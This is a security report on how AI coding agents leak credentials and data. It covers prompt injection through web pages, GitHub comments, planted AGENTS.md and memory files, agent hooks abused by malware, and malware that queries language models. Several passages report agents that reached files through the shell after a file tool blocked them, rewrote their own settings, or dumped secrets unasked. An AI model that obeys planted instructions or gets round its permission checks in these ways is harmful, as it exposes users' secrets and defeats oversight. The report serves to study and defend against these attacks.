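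McCarty attributes several of the empty results to the tools' file sandboxes. This is doubtful for Claude, because a limit enforced outside the model should give the same result every time, and Claude searched the whole disk in two runs out of ten with nothing changed. McCarty had started Claude in an empty folder, so the model may have varied in whether it took "the filesystem" to mean that folder or the entire disk. Gemini did run into a real limit, since its file-reading tool could not open a list outside the project folder, but it displayed the list with a shell command instead. Li and colleagues also found in their experiments that the shell could reach files that the file tools could not.

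GitGuardian calls the refusals an unintentional but valuable security control. They protected some people's files in August 2025, but an attacker who had tested each request a few times beforehand would have known which one to use with each tool. McCarty thinks this attacker was testing on live victims, because checking the request that always failed with Gemini would have taken minutes. His figures for these 2025 models come from a single computer and a small number of runs, so they are better evidence that the behaviour varied than of how often each request would work.

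### Listed files and found secrets

The largest file counts in McCarty's tests mostly reflect an unselective search. He describes the 181,071 files as containing potential credentials, but his request covered log files, licences, introductory notes and any other plain text. Every computer has a huge number of these files, and hardly any contain a password. The request also barred Claude from opening the files, so it could not check whether any particular one contained a secret. Wiz's figures imply less than one working secret per 200 uploaded files, a far lower precision than the 15% that plain pattern matching achieved in building SecretBench.

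All the requests described files by name, location or type. The one aimed at cryptocurrency listed folders to search and words to look for in file names, much like the fixed table in an infostealer. Gemini carried it out by writing an ordinary file-search command. The first attempt failed because two of the options do not work on a Mac, so Gemini removed them and tried again. This is an advantage over a script that stops on an error, but a programmer could have avoided the error by testing the command once on a Mac.

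The case therefore does not test the ability that Carlini and colleagues measured, recognising sensitive information by reading it. In Nichols's example, an intruder at a research company could use that ability by asking the agent for technical details of unreleased products, without knowing the code names that a keyword search would need. The published analyses of the Nx data contain no sign that this attacker tried anything similar.

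The malware used an agent that the victim had already installed, logged in to and paid for. This gave it little new access to files, because the script was already running under the user's account and then opened the files itself. Wiz suggests that the attacker wanted flexibility and a better chance of escaping detection, although more things could go wrong. A search request in plain English looks different from conventional malicious code, but the automated scanner of Socket, the company for which Gooding and colleagues wrote their analysis, still flagged the packages soon after they appeared.

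### Malware in an agent's start-up settings

The Nx script used the AI tools once, during installation. Malware from 2026 instead changes the agent's settings so that the malware runs again whenever the user starts work. *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026), by the security company Tenable, describes this technique in Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that travels through npm and other package registries, and in a variant called Miasma. Tenable found the technique while analysing malware from an actual attack campaign, but gives no number of victims.

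Claude Code and Gemini CLI both let the user specify hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. Developers use them to load credentials or check that the right software is installed, for example. The worm searches the home folder for AI tools' settings files and adds a hook that starts the malware. It leaves the existing hooks in place, so nothing looks broken. When the next session begins, the harness runs the new hook, and the malware collects credentials and spreads to every repository that the developer's GitHub token can reach.

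The harness runs the hook without involving the model, so even a model that refuses every suspicious request would give no protection, unlike in the Nx attack. Removing the infected package leaves the hook and the program it starts in place, because they are stored elsewhere on the disk. If the user replaces the stolen tokens but leaves the hook, the malware can collect the new ones at the next session.

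The worm attacks some other tools through prompt injection, which works only if the model follows the instructions the worm plants. Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot read instruction files in which a project's developers explain how they want the assistant to work. The worm adds text to these files that tells the model to run the malicious program at the start of each session without mentioning it to the user. Tenable reports the text but not how often models followed it. An attacker can also plant instructions without malware, for instance in a file that ends up in the user's Downloads folder.

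The campaign also interfered with AI tools that look for malware. The attackers had surrounded the worm's code with a long comment asking for help with biological and nuclear weapons. A scanner that uses a language model may refuse to process such a file, and if the software around it treats a refusal as "nothing found", the malware goes undetected. Refusals by the same models protected some Nx victims but could help an attacker here. Tenable recommends treating a scanner's refusal as a warning and sending the file to a conventional tool.

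The technique is likely to spread, partly because the code is now public. Phoenix Security, another vendor, reports that the group UNC6780 released Miasma under an open-source licence in June 2026, with instructions for operators, and that it can write itself into the settings of thirteen coding assistants. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) argue in *Beyond source code* that defenders have to widen their definition of a malicious file to include the files that coding agents trust. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* summarises a report of 8 September 2026 by Google's threat analysts. They found that UNC6780's credential stealer, which Google calls Dustmaker, adds or alters files in the hidden project folders of AI coding assistants. The group collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Security companies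 often give different names to related malware, so Dustmaker and Miasma may overlap and should not be counted as two independent cases.

### Malware that queries a model during an attack

Malware can also connect to a language model itself, so the attack does not depend on the victim using AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists several such programs and separates those its analysts had observed in operations from those still experimental. The table also includes HONESTCUE, which Google identified in September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

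| Malware | What it gets from the model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands that collect system details and copy documents | In use against targets in Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | A search for further secrets, through AI tools on the victim's computer | In use |
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of its own code, to avoid antivirus software | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Scripts that search, copy and encrypt files | Proof of concept |
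| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and runs more malware | No known attack campaign by February 2026 |

QUIETVAULT is probably the same malware as in the Nx case. Google describes it as a JavaScript program that steals GitHub and npm tokens, uses installed AI tools to search for more secrets and uploads the results to a public GitHub repository. All of these details match the Nx malware.

PROMPTSTEAL is the clearest example of malware that queried a language model during a real attack. Google says it was the first case it had observed, and attributes the malware to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government. The program is disguised as an image generator. While the user types descriptions of pictures, it sends two requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The first is for Windows commands that gather information about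 the computer and its network. The second is for commands that copy office documents, PDFs and text files from the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders. PROMPTSTEAL runs the returned commands without checking them and sends the results to the attackers' server.

Here again the model supplies commands that select files by folder and type, as the Nx requests did, without assessing individual documents. Any competent programmer could have written these commands into the malware. The attackers may have gained some protection from detection, because the malicious commands are not in the program when a scanner examines it, but they depended on an outside service and on access tokens that Google thinks they had stolen. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google regarded this kind of malware as still at an early stage but was closely watching its use of an open model. Google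 could disable the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX, which relied on Gemini, but it has no such control over a model that anyone can download and run.

PROMPTFLUX was unfinished when Google found it. Its author had disabled the part that replaces the program with a rewritten version, and Google judged that the malware could not compromise a computer or network in that state. HONESTCUE asks Gemini for code and runs the result in memory to leave fewer traces on the disk. Google believed HONESTCUE's developer was one person or a small group running tests, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

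PROMPTLOCK is the laboratory prototype from *Ransomware 3.0*. The security company ESET reported it in August 2025, and New York University researchers then confirmed that it was their prototype and that they had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. Google was therefore right to call it a proof of concept, and it should not count as a criminal attack.

By autumn 2026, Google was also reporting attackers who brought their own systems of agents. In one case described by Infosecurity Magazine, a criminal group used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to build a framework of several cooperating agents. After breaking into an organisation's cloud systems, the group planned, built and carried out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. Google also found a server with software for sorting and checking stolen credentials. The server held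 more than 23,800 of them, including keys for cloud and AI services.

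## How a user's own agent comes to leak data

The attackers behind the Nx malware had to get a program onto each victim's computer before they could use the AI tools there. With prompt injection, an attacker only has to put text where an agent will read it. Agents also leak data that nobody set out to steal, for example when a command containing a password is saved in a file that ends up in a public code project.

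### Why planted text works

The user's request, file contents and tool results reach the model as one sequence of text. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, call this the root of the problem for agents that read text from strangers.

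Model companies try to compensate for this by training the model to give some message roles priority over others. OpenAI uses five roles, ranked from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A web page arrives in the tool role, so the model should treat it as information, not as an instruction. But training doesn't guarantee that the model will always follow this ranking, and an attacker needs only one case where it doesn't.

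Harnesses also mark the start and end of each piece of text with tags like those in the source of a web page. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in Your Agent's Context?* that these tags are ordinary text, which anyone can type. An attacker who writes an add-on's description can include a false closing tag, and the model may then treat the rest of the description as text from the harness.

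Filtering the input for suspicious phrases works poorly. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub posts for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by the projects' owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Many of the false alarms contained ordinary English that happened to match, and others came from people discussing prompt injection. Such a search also misses injections that are worded differently or written in other languages.

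### From a web page to an attacker's server

In October 2026 Adversa AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, demonstrated a complete leak with GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal (Heaton, 2026, *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*). The researchers asked the agent to read a single web page while it was in autopilot mode, in which it carries out successive steps without asking for approval.

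The page's text entered the model's input. It included hidden, scrambled instructions that safety filters could not read, along with the means to unscramble them. The agent unscrambled the instructions and treated them as its own plan. It then opened a file where many projects keep the passwords and keys for their live service, and sent the contents to the attacker's server. The contents arrived 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the computer.

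None of these steps was unusual, since agents routinely fetch pages, decode data, open settings files and contact servers. The leak needed all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, which a developer combines by letting an agent browse the web from a project folder that contains live credentials. Besides defeating the filters, the scrambling may have made the model more likely to follow the instruction, because it first became readable in the agent's own output rather than on a stranger's page.

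One model carried out the attack in half of Adversa's attempts, while two others refused. If the user leaves model selection on Auto, Copilot picks the model, and Adversa notes that the user doesn't see which one. The same page could therefore be harmless in one session and leak the user's database password in the next. The rate applies only to this page, and an attacker could keep rewriting the page to try to make the attack work on the other models.

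GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability. It told The Register, a technology news site, that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. This is partly fair, since autopilot mode is optional and the user names the page. But a user can't inspect instructions that the page hides, and people want such an agent partly to read pages they haven't read themselves. Heaton takes GitHub's answer to mean that users are responsible for both what the agent reads and what it can access while reading.

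### Where planted text gets in

An attacker can plant text in web pages and in other places. These places differ in who can write to them and in how long the text keeps its effect.

| Entry point | Who can write there | When the agent reads it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, emails, bug reports | Almost anyone | When a task calls for it | Usually until the session ends |
| Project instruction files | The project's developers, outside contributors, malware, sometimes a website | When a session starts in the folder, or when the agent works on files there | As long as the file stays in the folder |
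| Memory files | The user, and the agent itself | Mostly at the start of each session | Across sessions, sometimes in every project |
| Third-party tools and skills | Their publishers, and anyone whose text a tool fetches | Descriptions at the start, results at each use | Until the user removes them |

### Public comments and bug reports

On GitHub, anyone with an account can report a bug or open a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. Many projects now have agents that read these posts automatically, often with access to the project's credentials. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how the security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University attacked three such agents. Guan put instructions for Anthropic's code-review agent into the title of a pull request, and the agent published an Anthropic key and a GitHub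 token in a comment, as if they were findings of the review. Google's agent posted its Gemini key in much the same way. The attacker needed no server to receive the data because it appeared on a page he could read.

GitHub protected its Copilot agent by removing secrets from the environment of shell commands, scanning for credentials and limiting network connections. Guan got past all three protections. The program that had started the shell still held the secrets, a simple encoding hid them from the scanner, and the agent sent them out in an ordinary code upload to GitHub, which the firewall had to allow. Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent as critical, and Google paid a bounty of $1,337. GitHub at first called the problem a known limitation of the design, then reopened the report and paid $500.

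These were demonstrations. To find out how often people attempt such attacks, Nakibly, of the security company Radware and the Technion, and Babo, also of Radware, searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests and comments for text that GitHub does not display but an agent receives. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. One was in a bug report submitted to Google's Gemini CLI project in July 2026. The visible text was an ordinary complaint about a crash. In the hidden text, the attacker claimed that the agent that looks for duplicate reports was in maintenance mode, and instructed it to store the project's GitHub token, encoded, under a name that looked like the agent's normal output. Any later step that printed this output would have published the token.

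The attacks were rare but carefully prepared. More than half targeted a project's own agents for sorting reports, reviewing code or running tests. One in five named the target's real tools or output fields, so those attackers must have studied the project's setup. Nakibly and Babo then replayed all 43 attacks against five models in a closed test. One small, fast model carried out about eight of them (19%). None succeeded when the researchers removed the hidden comments before the model read the text.

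The count is probably too low because the search covered only hidden text. It would have missed Guan's pull-request title, which was in plain view. Two thirds of the 2,281 hidden messages to AI agents that the study confirmed came from projects coordinating their own agents, for instance by marking which agent had taken on a task, so a project cannot simply treat all hidden text as hostile. Anyone who can comment can imitate these markers, including those that ten projects used to record that a change had passed review or could skip a check.

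### Instruction files in a project folder

Codex looks for a project's instructions in AGENTS.md, and Claude Code looks in CLAUDE.md. The harness loads this file when a session starts, and the model is meant to follow it. An attacker who controls the file therefore has much less need to trick the model into treating ordinary text as an instruction.

Even a README, a project's introductory page, can help an attacker gain access to a developer's machine. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, a Mozilla security research programme. The README contained normal setup steps, but the program was designed to fail on first use. Its error message contained a command that would supposedly complete the setup. When run, the command fetched further instructions from an internet address record controlled by the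 attacker and executed them, giving the attacker a live connection to the machine with the developer's permissions.

The agent in this demonstration encountered no suspicious text, and the project contained no malicious code for it or a scanner to find. The agent was setting up a program and recovering from an error, which is what developers use it for. Many human developers would have run the same command. 0DIN gives no success rate. It recommends that agents show what a command will execute, not just the command itself.

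Forever Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, opens its October 2026 report *Markdown Is the New Executable* with an alert from a customer's computer, where a coding agent was about to install a known malicious package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Nobody at the customer's company had put the file there or knew how it had arrived. The researchers showed that a web page can save a file with this name to Downloads without the visitor's approval, so a website is a plausible source, though this doesn't prove that one planted this file.

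Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes researchers' tests of a malicious file aimed at OpenAI's Codex. When the researchers opened Codex in the Downloads folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opens a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, whatever the project. The planted file was 13 kilobytes of dull engineering guidelines, which seems to have mattered, because Codex refused a short request to install a package.

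The researchers wrote a different attack for Claude Code because they found Claude much harder to fool. Their file presented a settings change as routing requests through a company's internal gateway, but the change sent Claude Code's requests, which normally go to Anthropic, to a server the researchers controlled. Claude made the change about 50% of the time. Each request carries the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account without running any code on the victim's computer. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run code in the same session. Because the attacks differ, the 90% and 50% figures don't show how much safer one product is than the other.

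Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in folders it trusts, but it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. The attack therefore depends on people running a coding agent in Downloads, and it is uncertain how common that is. Forever Security says that about half of its customers do so, but those customers are companies, not individual users. The summary of the same report instead gives half as the share of companies whose employees use such assistants at all.

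The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. This is debatable, since operating systems usually record which files a browser has downloaded, and a harness could ask the user before following a downloaded instruction file. For now, the researchers advise against starting an agent in Downloads. Anyone who finds a planted file there should assume that the login token has leaked and replace it.

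### Memory files and context privilege escalation

Text from a web page normally disappears from the model's input when the session ends, but memory files stay on disk. The harness loads them in later sessions so that the agent can keep track of the user's preferences and the state of a project. Since the agent can usually write to these files, an attacker can plant text telling it to copy the attacker's instructions into one.

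Li, Cui and colleagues, a team at the University of Illinois, call this context privilege escalation. They describe every source of text in the model's input by three properties:

source = (content, role, scope)

The role is the priority that the harness assigns to the text. The scope is how widely the harness uses it, with three levels:

session < project < user

A source with session scope lasts for one session, one with project scope returns whenever the agent works in that project, and one with user scope returns in all of the user's projects. Privilege escalation happens when an attacker's content moves from one source to another with a higher role or a wider scope. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to save a note in the project's memory file, and the agent follows it. The note had the tool role and session scope when the agent read it on the page. In the next session, the agent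 reads it from the memory file, where it has a higher role and project scope. The model now has more reason to obey the note, and nothing in the file shows that a stranger wrote it.

Sometimes the harness gives an outsider's text a higher role without any help from the model. When Claude Code starts in a project that uses Git, a program that tracks changes to code, it reads the five latest commit messages (developers' short descriptions of their changes) and puts them in the part of the input with the highest role. An outsider could propose harmless code with a planted instruction in the commit message, and the instruction would already be in that part of the input when Claude reviewed the proposal. Gemini CLI includes the names of the files in a folder in its input, so a file name can contain an instruction. With Codex, a contributor could add a file that replaces the project's review rules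 with their own.

The researchers built a tool to look for these weaknesses in 12 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A language model reads each harness's source code and lists the places the harness takes text from. The tool then puts a random marker in each place and checks whether the marker appears in the harness's requests to the model, and in which role. It starts the harness twice in one folder and once in another to determine the scope. An ordinary program compares the markers, so the language model cannot invent a result.

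To test an attack, the tool first runs the agent with an instruction in a lower-privilege source and checks whether the agent copies it to a higher-privilege one. It then deletes the original instruction, restarts the agent and gives it an unrelated task, such as summarising the project. Finally, it checks whether the agent also follows the copied instruction, which is to do something harmless such as print a greeting. The team found 282 vulnerable sources and demonstrated complete attacks on all 12 harnesses. The count of 282 includes a file twice if the harness can load it from two places. It doesn't measure how often models obey the copied text, which depends on the model and the task.

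Ten of the 12 agents could also rewrite their own configuration when they ran in a mode without approval prompts, while Claude Code and Aider still asked the user. A changed configuration can add hooks, which are commands that run automatically. The Miasma malware also used hooks to survive a restart. The researchers informed all the vendors, and new versions of Codex and Gemini CLI contain measures against the attacks. Anthropic expects the problem to grow because agents keep more text from one session to the next. It also warns that if a main agent trusts a helper agent's summary more than the web page it summarizes, text planted on that page gains authority by passing through the helper.

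### Third-party tools and skills

Agents connect to databases, mail and other services through helper programs, usually using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An attacker can exploit a helper by hiding instructions in the text it returns or by making the helper itself malicious.

A malicious helper program can leak a user's data without manipulating the model. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports Adversa AI's finding that in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, a settings file inside a project can name helper programs, which the harness starts once the user accepts a single prompt to trust the folder. The helper then runs with the user's permissions and can read keys or contact a server before the model has done anything. Adversa also demonstrated the attack on a build server, where Claude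 Code runs without a screen and displays no prompt.

Skills are mostly text, but seven of the 12 harnesses that Li, Cui and colleagues studied load skill names and descriptions into the model's input in the highest-ranking role. Claude Code also looks for skills in the folders it works on, so a downloaded archive can bring in a skill that the user never chose to install. A Claude Code skill can also contain commands that the harness runs while loading the text, to fill in current information. Commands in a malicious skill run with the same permissions as the agent.

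Checking a helper program's code solves only part of the problem. Anthropic gives the example of an audited GitHub connector that passes every malware check but still delivers a README with planted instructions, because it is designed to fetch what other people wrote. Users can inspect a helper on their own computer and keep it at a fixed version, but the operator of a remote service can change what it does at any time after the user has approved it.

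### When the user passes on the instruction

Planted text reaches an agent through sources that have less authority than the user's own messages. An attacker can avoid this obstacle by persuading the user to type the instruction. In Anthropic's exercise with the deceived employee, Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 attempts, whereas planted text succeeded against Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on the red-teaming benchmark. The tests were too different for an exact comparison, but a gap this large is consistent with Anthropic's explanation that the model's internal defences rely on what the user appears to want.

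Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. Some contractors would probably have asked why a colleague needed their cloud credentials at an outside address. A model could learn to ask too, but developers send credentials to outside services whenever they log in from a program, so a model that objected every time would be hard to work with. Anthropic concludes that only limits outside the model work in this situation. Those limits would have to keep Claude from reading the credentials file or block the outgoing request.

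After the exercise, staff discussed the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack chat and included its text, until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The attacker had needed a person to type the prompt, but now agents could find it on their own. Anthropic added a unique marker to the conversation so that it could tell if any of them picked up the text.

### Secrets that agents expose by accident

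Agents sometimes expose secrets when nobody, not even a deceived user, has asked them to. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case from NordLayer, which sells network security and AI Scout, a tool that monitors AI use at work. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file and instead read out all the computer's environment variables, including live passwords. It had also read entire configuration files in ten sessions, when it presumably needed only a few settings. The assistant admitted the leak, but an agent may not remember such a lesson in its next session.

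A developer with a missing configuration file might also check the environment variables, but would normally look up one by name. Once the agent has printed them all, the passwords in them have reached the model provider and probably a transcript on the disk, but no attacker has them yet. The risk is much greater if a later step copies them into a file that the user publishes.

Claude Code's approval prompts have caused leaks of this kind. A user who is tired of approving the same shell command can turn off the prompt for it, and Claude Code then saves a rule in a settings file in the project folder. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, the rule sometimes contains the exact command, including any password in it. The security company Apiiro reproduced this with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributes it to the harness, not the model. TechTalks'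 *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes an earlier search by another company, Lakera, for the same file in npm packages.

Two other companies have looked at secrets in public code more broadly. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) reports that Hush Security examined the settings files where coding agents keep their MCP connections. GitGuardian compared commits (saved sets of changes to a project) made with Claude Code's help to those made without it. All four companies sell products that address the problem they measured.

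| Who counted | What it sells | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro | Application security | 104,185 Claude Code settings files on public GitHub pages | 1,122 files (1.1%) contained a real secret |
| Lakera, part of Check Point | Security for AI systems | 428 copies of the same file, found in about 46,500 npm packages | 33 files (7.7%) contained working credentials |
| Hush Security | Access management for software | Credential fields in about 82,000 public settings files | 12% of the fields contained the credential itself |
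| GitGuardian | Detection of leaked secrets | Public commits on GitHub | 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, against 1.5% of all commits |

The percentages have different bases, so they can't be ranked against each other. Apiiro and Hush Security did not test whether the credentials still worked, and the fields that Hush Security counted may have been filled in by people as often as by agents. Only GitGuardian makes a comparison with ordinary programming, and it warns against blaming the tool for the difference. Claude Code users may, for example, write more programs that need keys for outside services, or have less experience handling those keys. None of the four measured how often an agent reads a secret that its task doesn't require, which happens on private computers and leaves no public trace.

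Anthropic and Apiiro disagree about who is responsible for the exposed settings files. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, argued that people must have added the exposed copies by hand, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when it creates it. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, Apiiro answered that this instruction is stored in the developer's personal Git settings, not in the project, so it has no effect on a copy on another computer. It also has no effect on a file that someone has already committed. In 539 of 1,105 affected projects, Claude was named as co-author of the commit that changed the file. This weakens Cherny's argument, although some of those users may have told Claude to commit everything in the folder.

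Scanners caught only some of these secrets. Of the 1,122 files, Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. A password in the middle of a typed command has no set format for a scanner to match. Deleting the password afterwards does not help much, because Git keeps earlier versions of every file. Hush Security checked the history of 7,681 settings files with credentials in them, up to seven versions back. In 243 of them, anyone could still read a secret in an older version after it had been removed from the current one. The owner has to replace such a credential at the service that issued it.

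## Permission rules, approval prompts and operating-system privacy controls

A model can only request an action, and the harness carries it out, so the harness is a natural place to stop a leak. Permission rules determine which requests the harness carries out, which it refuses and which it asks the user to approve. They work best for actions that someone can describe in advance. They are weaker against an agent that keeps trying alternatives after a refusal, because a rule usually covers one tool and several tools can reach the same file.

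### Allow, ask and deny rules

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule: allow rules let an action run without approval, ask rules make the harness ask the user for approval, and deny rules block the action. A developer might allow the command that runs the project's tests, require approval before any upload, and deny access to environment files. Anthropic stresses that the harness enforces these rules, not the model. An instruction in CLAUDE.md to leave environment files alone may influence what Claude tries to do, but it doesn't change what the harness permits.

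According to Anthropic's developer guide, the harness checks each request against the deny rules first, then the session's permission mode, then the allow rules. If none of these allows or blocks the request, the harness asks the user. The modes differ in how much they allow without asking.

| Mode | What runs without a question |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project, and anything an allow rule covers |
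| Accept edits | The same, plus changes to files |
| Plan | Reading and searching, while the agent prepares a plan for the user to approve |
| Auto | Whatever a second model judges to be safe |
| Don't ask | Only what the rules already allow (the harness refuses the rest) |
| Bypass permissions | Everything that no deny rule blocks |

Anthropic confirms that deny rules apply in every mode, so any that a user has written still work after they turn off all approval prompts. But Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured, so a user who has written no deny rules has no file restrictions in bypass mode.

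According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. A project's settings file cannot switch on auto or bypass mode, so opening a stranger's project doesn't turn off the prompts. A program that starts the agent can still turn them off, as the Nx malware did on its victims' computers.

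### Why a file rule may not cover the shell

Even if a rule blocks the file-reading tool from opening an environment file, the agent can still use the shell to run a script that opens it. A harness can detect a command that plainly prints a forbidden file, but it cannot determine everything a script will do from the command that starts it.

Li and colleagues tested this in *Ring-0 by Default* by running Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in fresh containers with no route to the internet, all connected to the same OpenAI model. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, to test whether the harness would block an action regardless of the model's decisions. In the others, the model chose the tool calls, and the researchers repeated each test five times.

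Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in bypass mode. In all five runs with a real model, the model still wrote the file outside the folder by using the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. No one was attacking the agent, which had found another way to finish its task. The same gap exists for network requests. The page-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which machine they will contact, but a shell command reached an internal machine under all three harnesses.

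The researchers note that five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. This uncertainty doesn't affect the scripted runs, which show that the route is open regardless of how often a model takes it.

Helper agents also inherit permissions from the main agent that starts them. In all 45 runs, the helper could write outside the project folder if and only if the main agent could. A user who relaxes the rules for one agent therefore relaxes them for every helper it starts.

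### Three tests for a reference monitor

In 1972 James Anderson, writing for the US Air Force, set out three requirements for the part of a computer system that checks access to data. Every access must go through it, the programs it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough to verify that it works. Security engineers call a part that meets all three requirements a reference monitor.

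Li and colleagues applied these tests to common defences for agents, and the table gives their verdicts on three. The row on single-tool rules comes from applying the same tests to their experimental results.

| Defence | Covers every access? | Safe from alteration? | Open to verification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule written in the model's instructions | No | No | No |
| Permission rule on a single tool | No, another tool may reach the same file | Not in bypass mode | Mostly |
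| Hook that checks tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Sandbox enforced by the operating system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A written instruction fails all three tests because planted text can contradict it, and nobody can check in advance how the model will respond. The verdict on hooks looks generous. A hook sees the tool call but not what a program started by that call does afterwards. Harnesses also keep hooks in their settings files, and all three agents changed their own settings file in bypass mode in five runs out of five. (The experiment showed that they could write to the file, not that the harness then used the new settings.)

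The paper bases its comparison of 116 operating-system mechanisms on the same tests. It classes 65 as missing and 26 as degraded. A degraded mechanism exists, but its protection depends on the model obeying instructions or on a check that can be bypassed by another route. The researchers consider these the most dangerous because the system appears to be protected. A file rule that the shell can bypass belongs in this group.

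The count of 65 is a careful judgement rather than a measurement. The thirteen experiments covered 25 of the mechanisms. Their results matched the paper analysis for 16, made it more precise for seven and changed the verdict from missing to degraded for two. For most of the others, the researchers relied on product documentation and their own reasoning. The list of mechanisms comes from textbooks, so the count includes the lack of a debugger, which matters little to someone worried about leaks.

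### How carefully people read approval prompts

When no rule applies, the user decides. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of the prompts they saw, and its newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users review requests carefully. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of them. A comparison with plans is slightly more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests. However, users also reject plans because of taste, and they have little reason to object to a command that runs tests.

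Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the research vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. So fatigue made them less likely to refuse, but most approved the command even early in a session.

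The participants may have been less careful than they would be at home, because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic had a product to promote with the result. Even so, people would have to be several times more careful on their own computers for approval prompts to catch most of the dangerous commands.

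*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows the script to run any commands it contains.

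Even when a command is clear, the user may be unable to judge whether it is safe. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information the user needs may not be in the action itself. For instance, whether it is safe to upload a report depends on what the agent copied into it twenty steps earlier.

Many users respond to approval prompts by giving broad permission once. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. In Anthropic's data, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. That figure includes 5% who allowed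 every shell command and another 43% with rules for interpreters such as Python, which are almost as broad because a Python script can run any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting can stop an agent that is drifting off its task, but it is much less useful against a leak, which may be over in seconds.

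Asking for approval more often can even reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited budget and calculates that, once reviewers tire, a harness that asks about every risky action can be less safe than one that asks about fewer. The result comes from a model of reviewers, not a study of people, but it is consistent with the drop from 17% to 5%.

Narrower permissions may help. *Options, Not Clicks* describes a system that replaces a blanket "Always Allow" with permission limited to, for example, one folder or one group of email addresses. Study participants granted lasting permission 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts, and each grant covered much less. Sandboxing reduces the number of approval prompts, by 84% in Anthropic's case, because a command that cannot do much harm doesn't need approval. Most commercial agents offer neither kind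 of fine control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews five of them and finds that often the only alternative to constant prompts is an automatic reviewer that users can hardly adjust.

### Automatic approval

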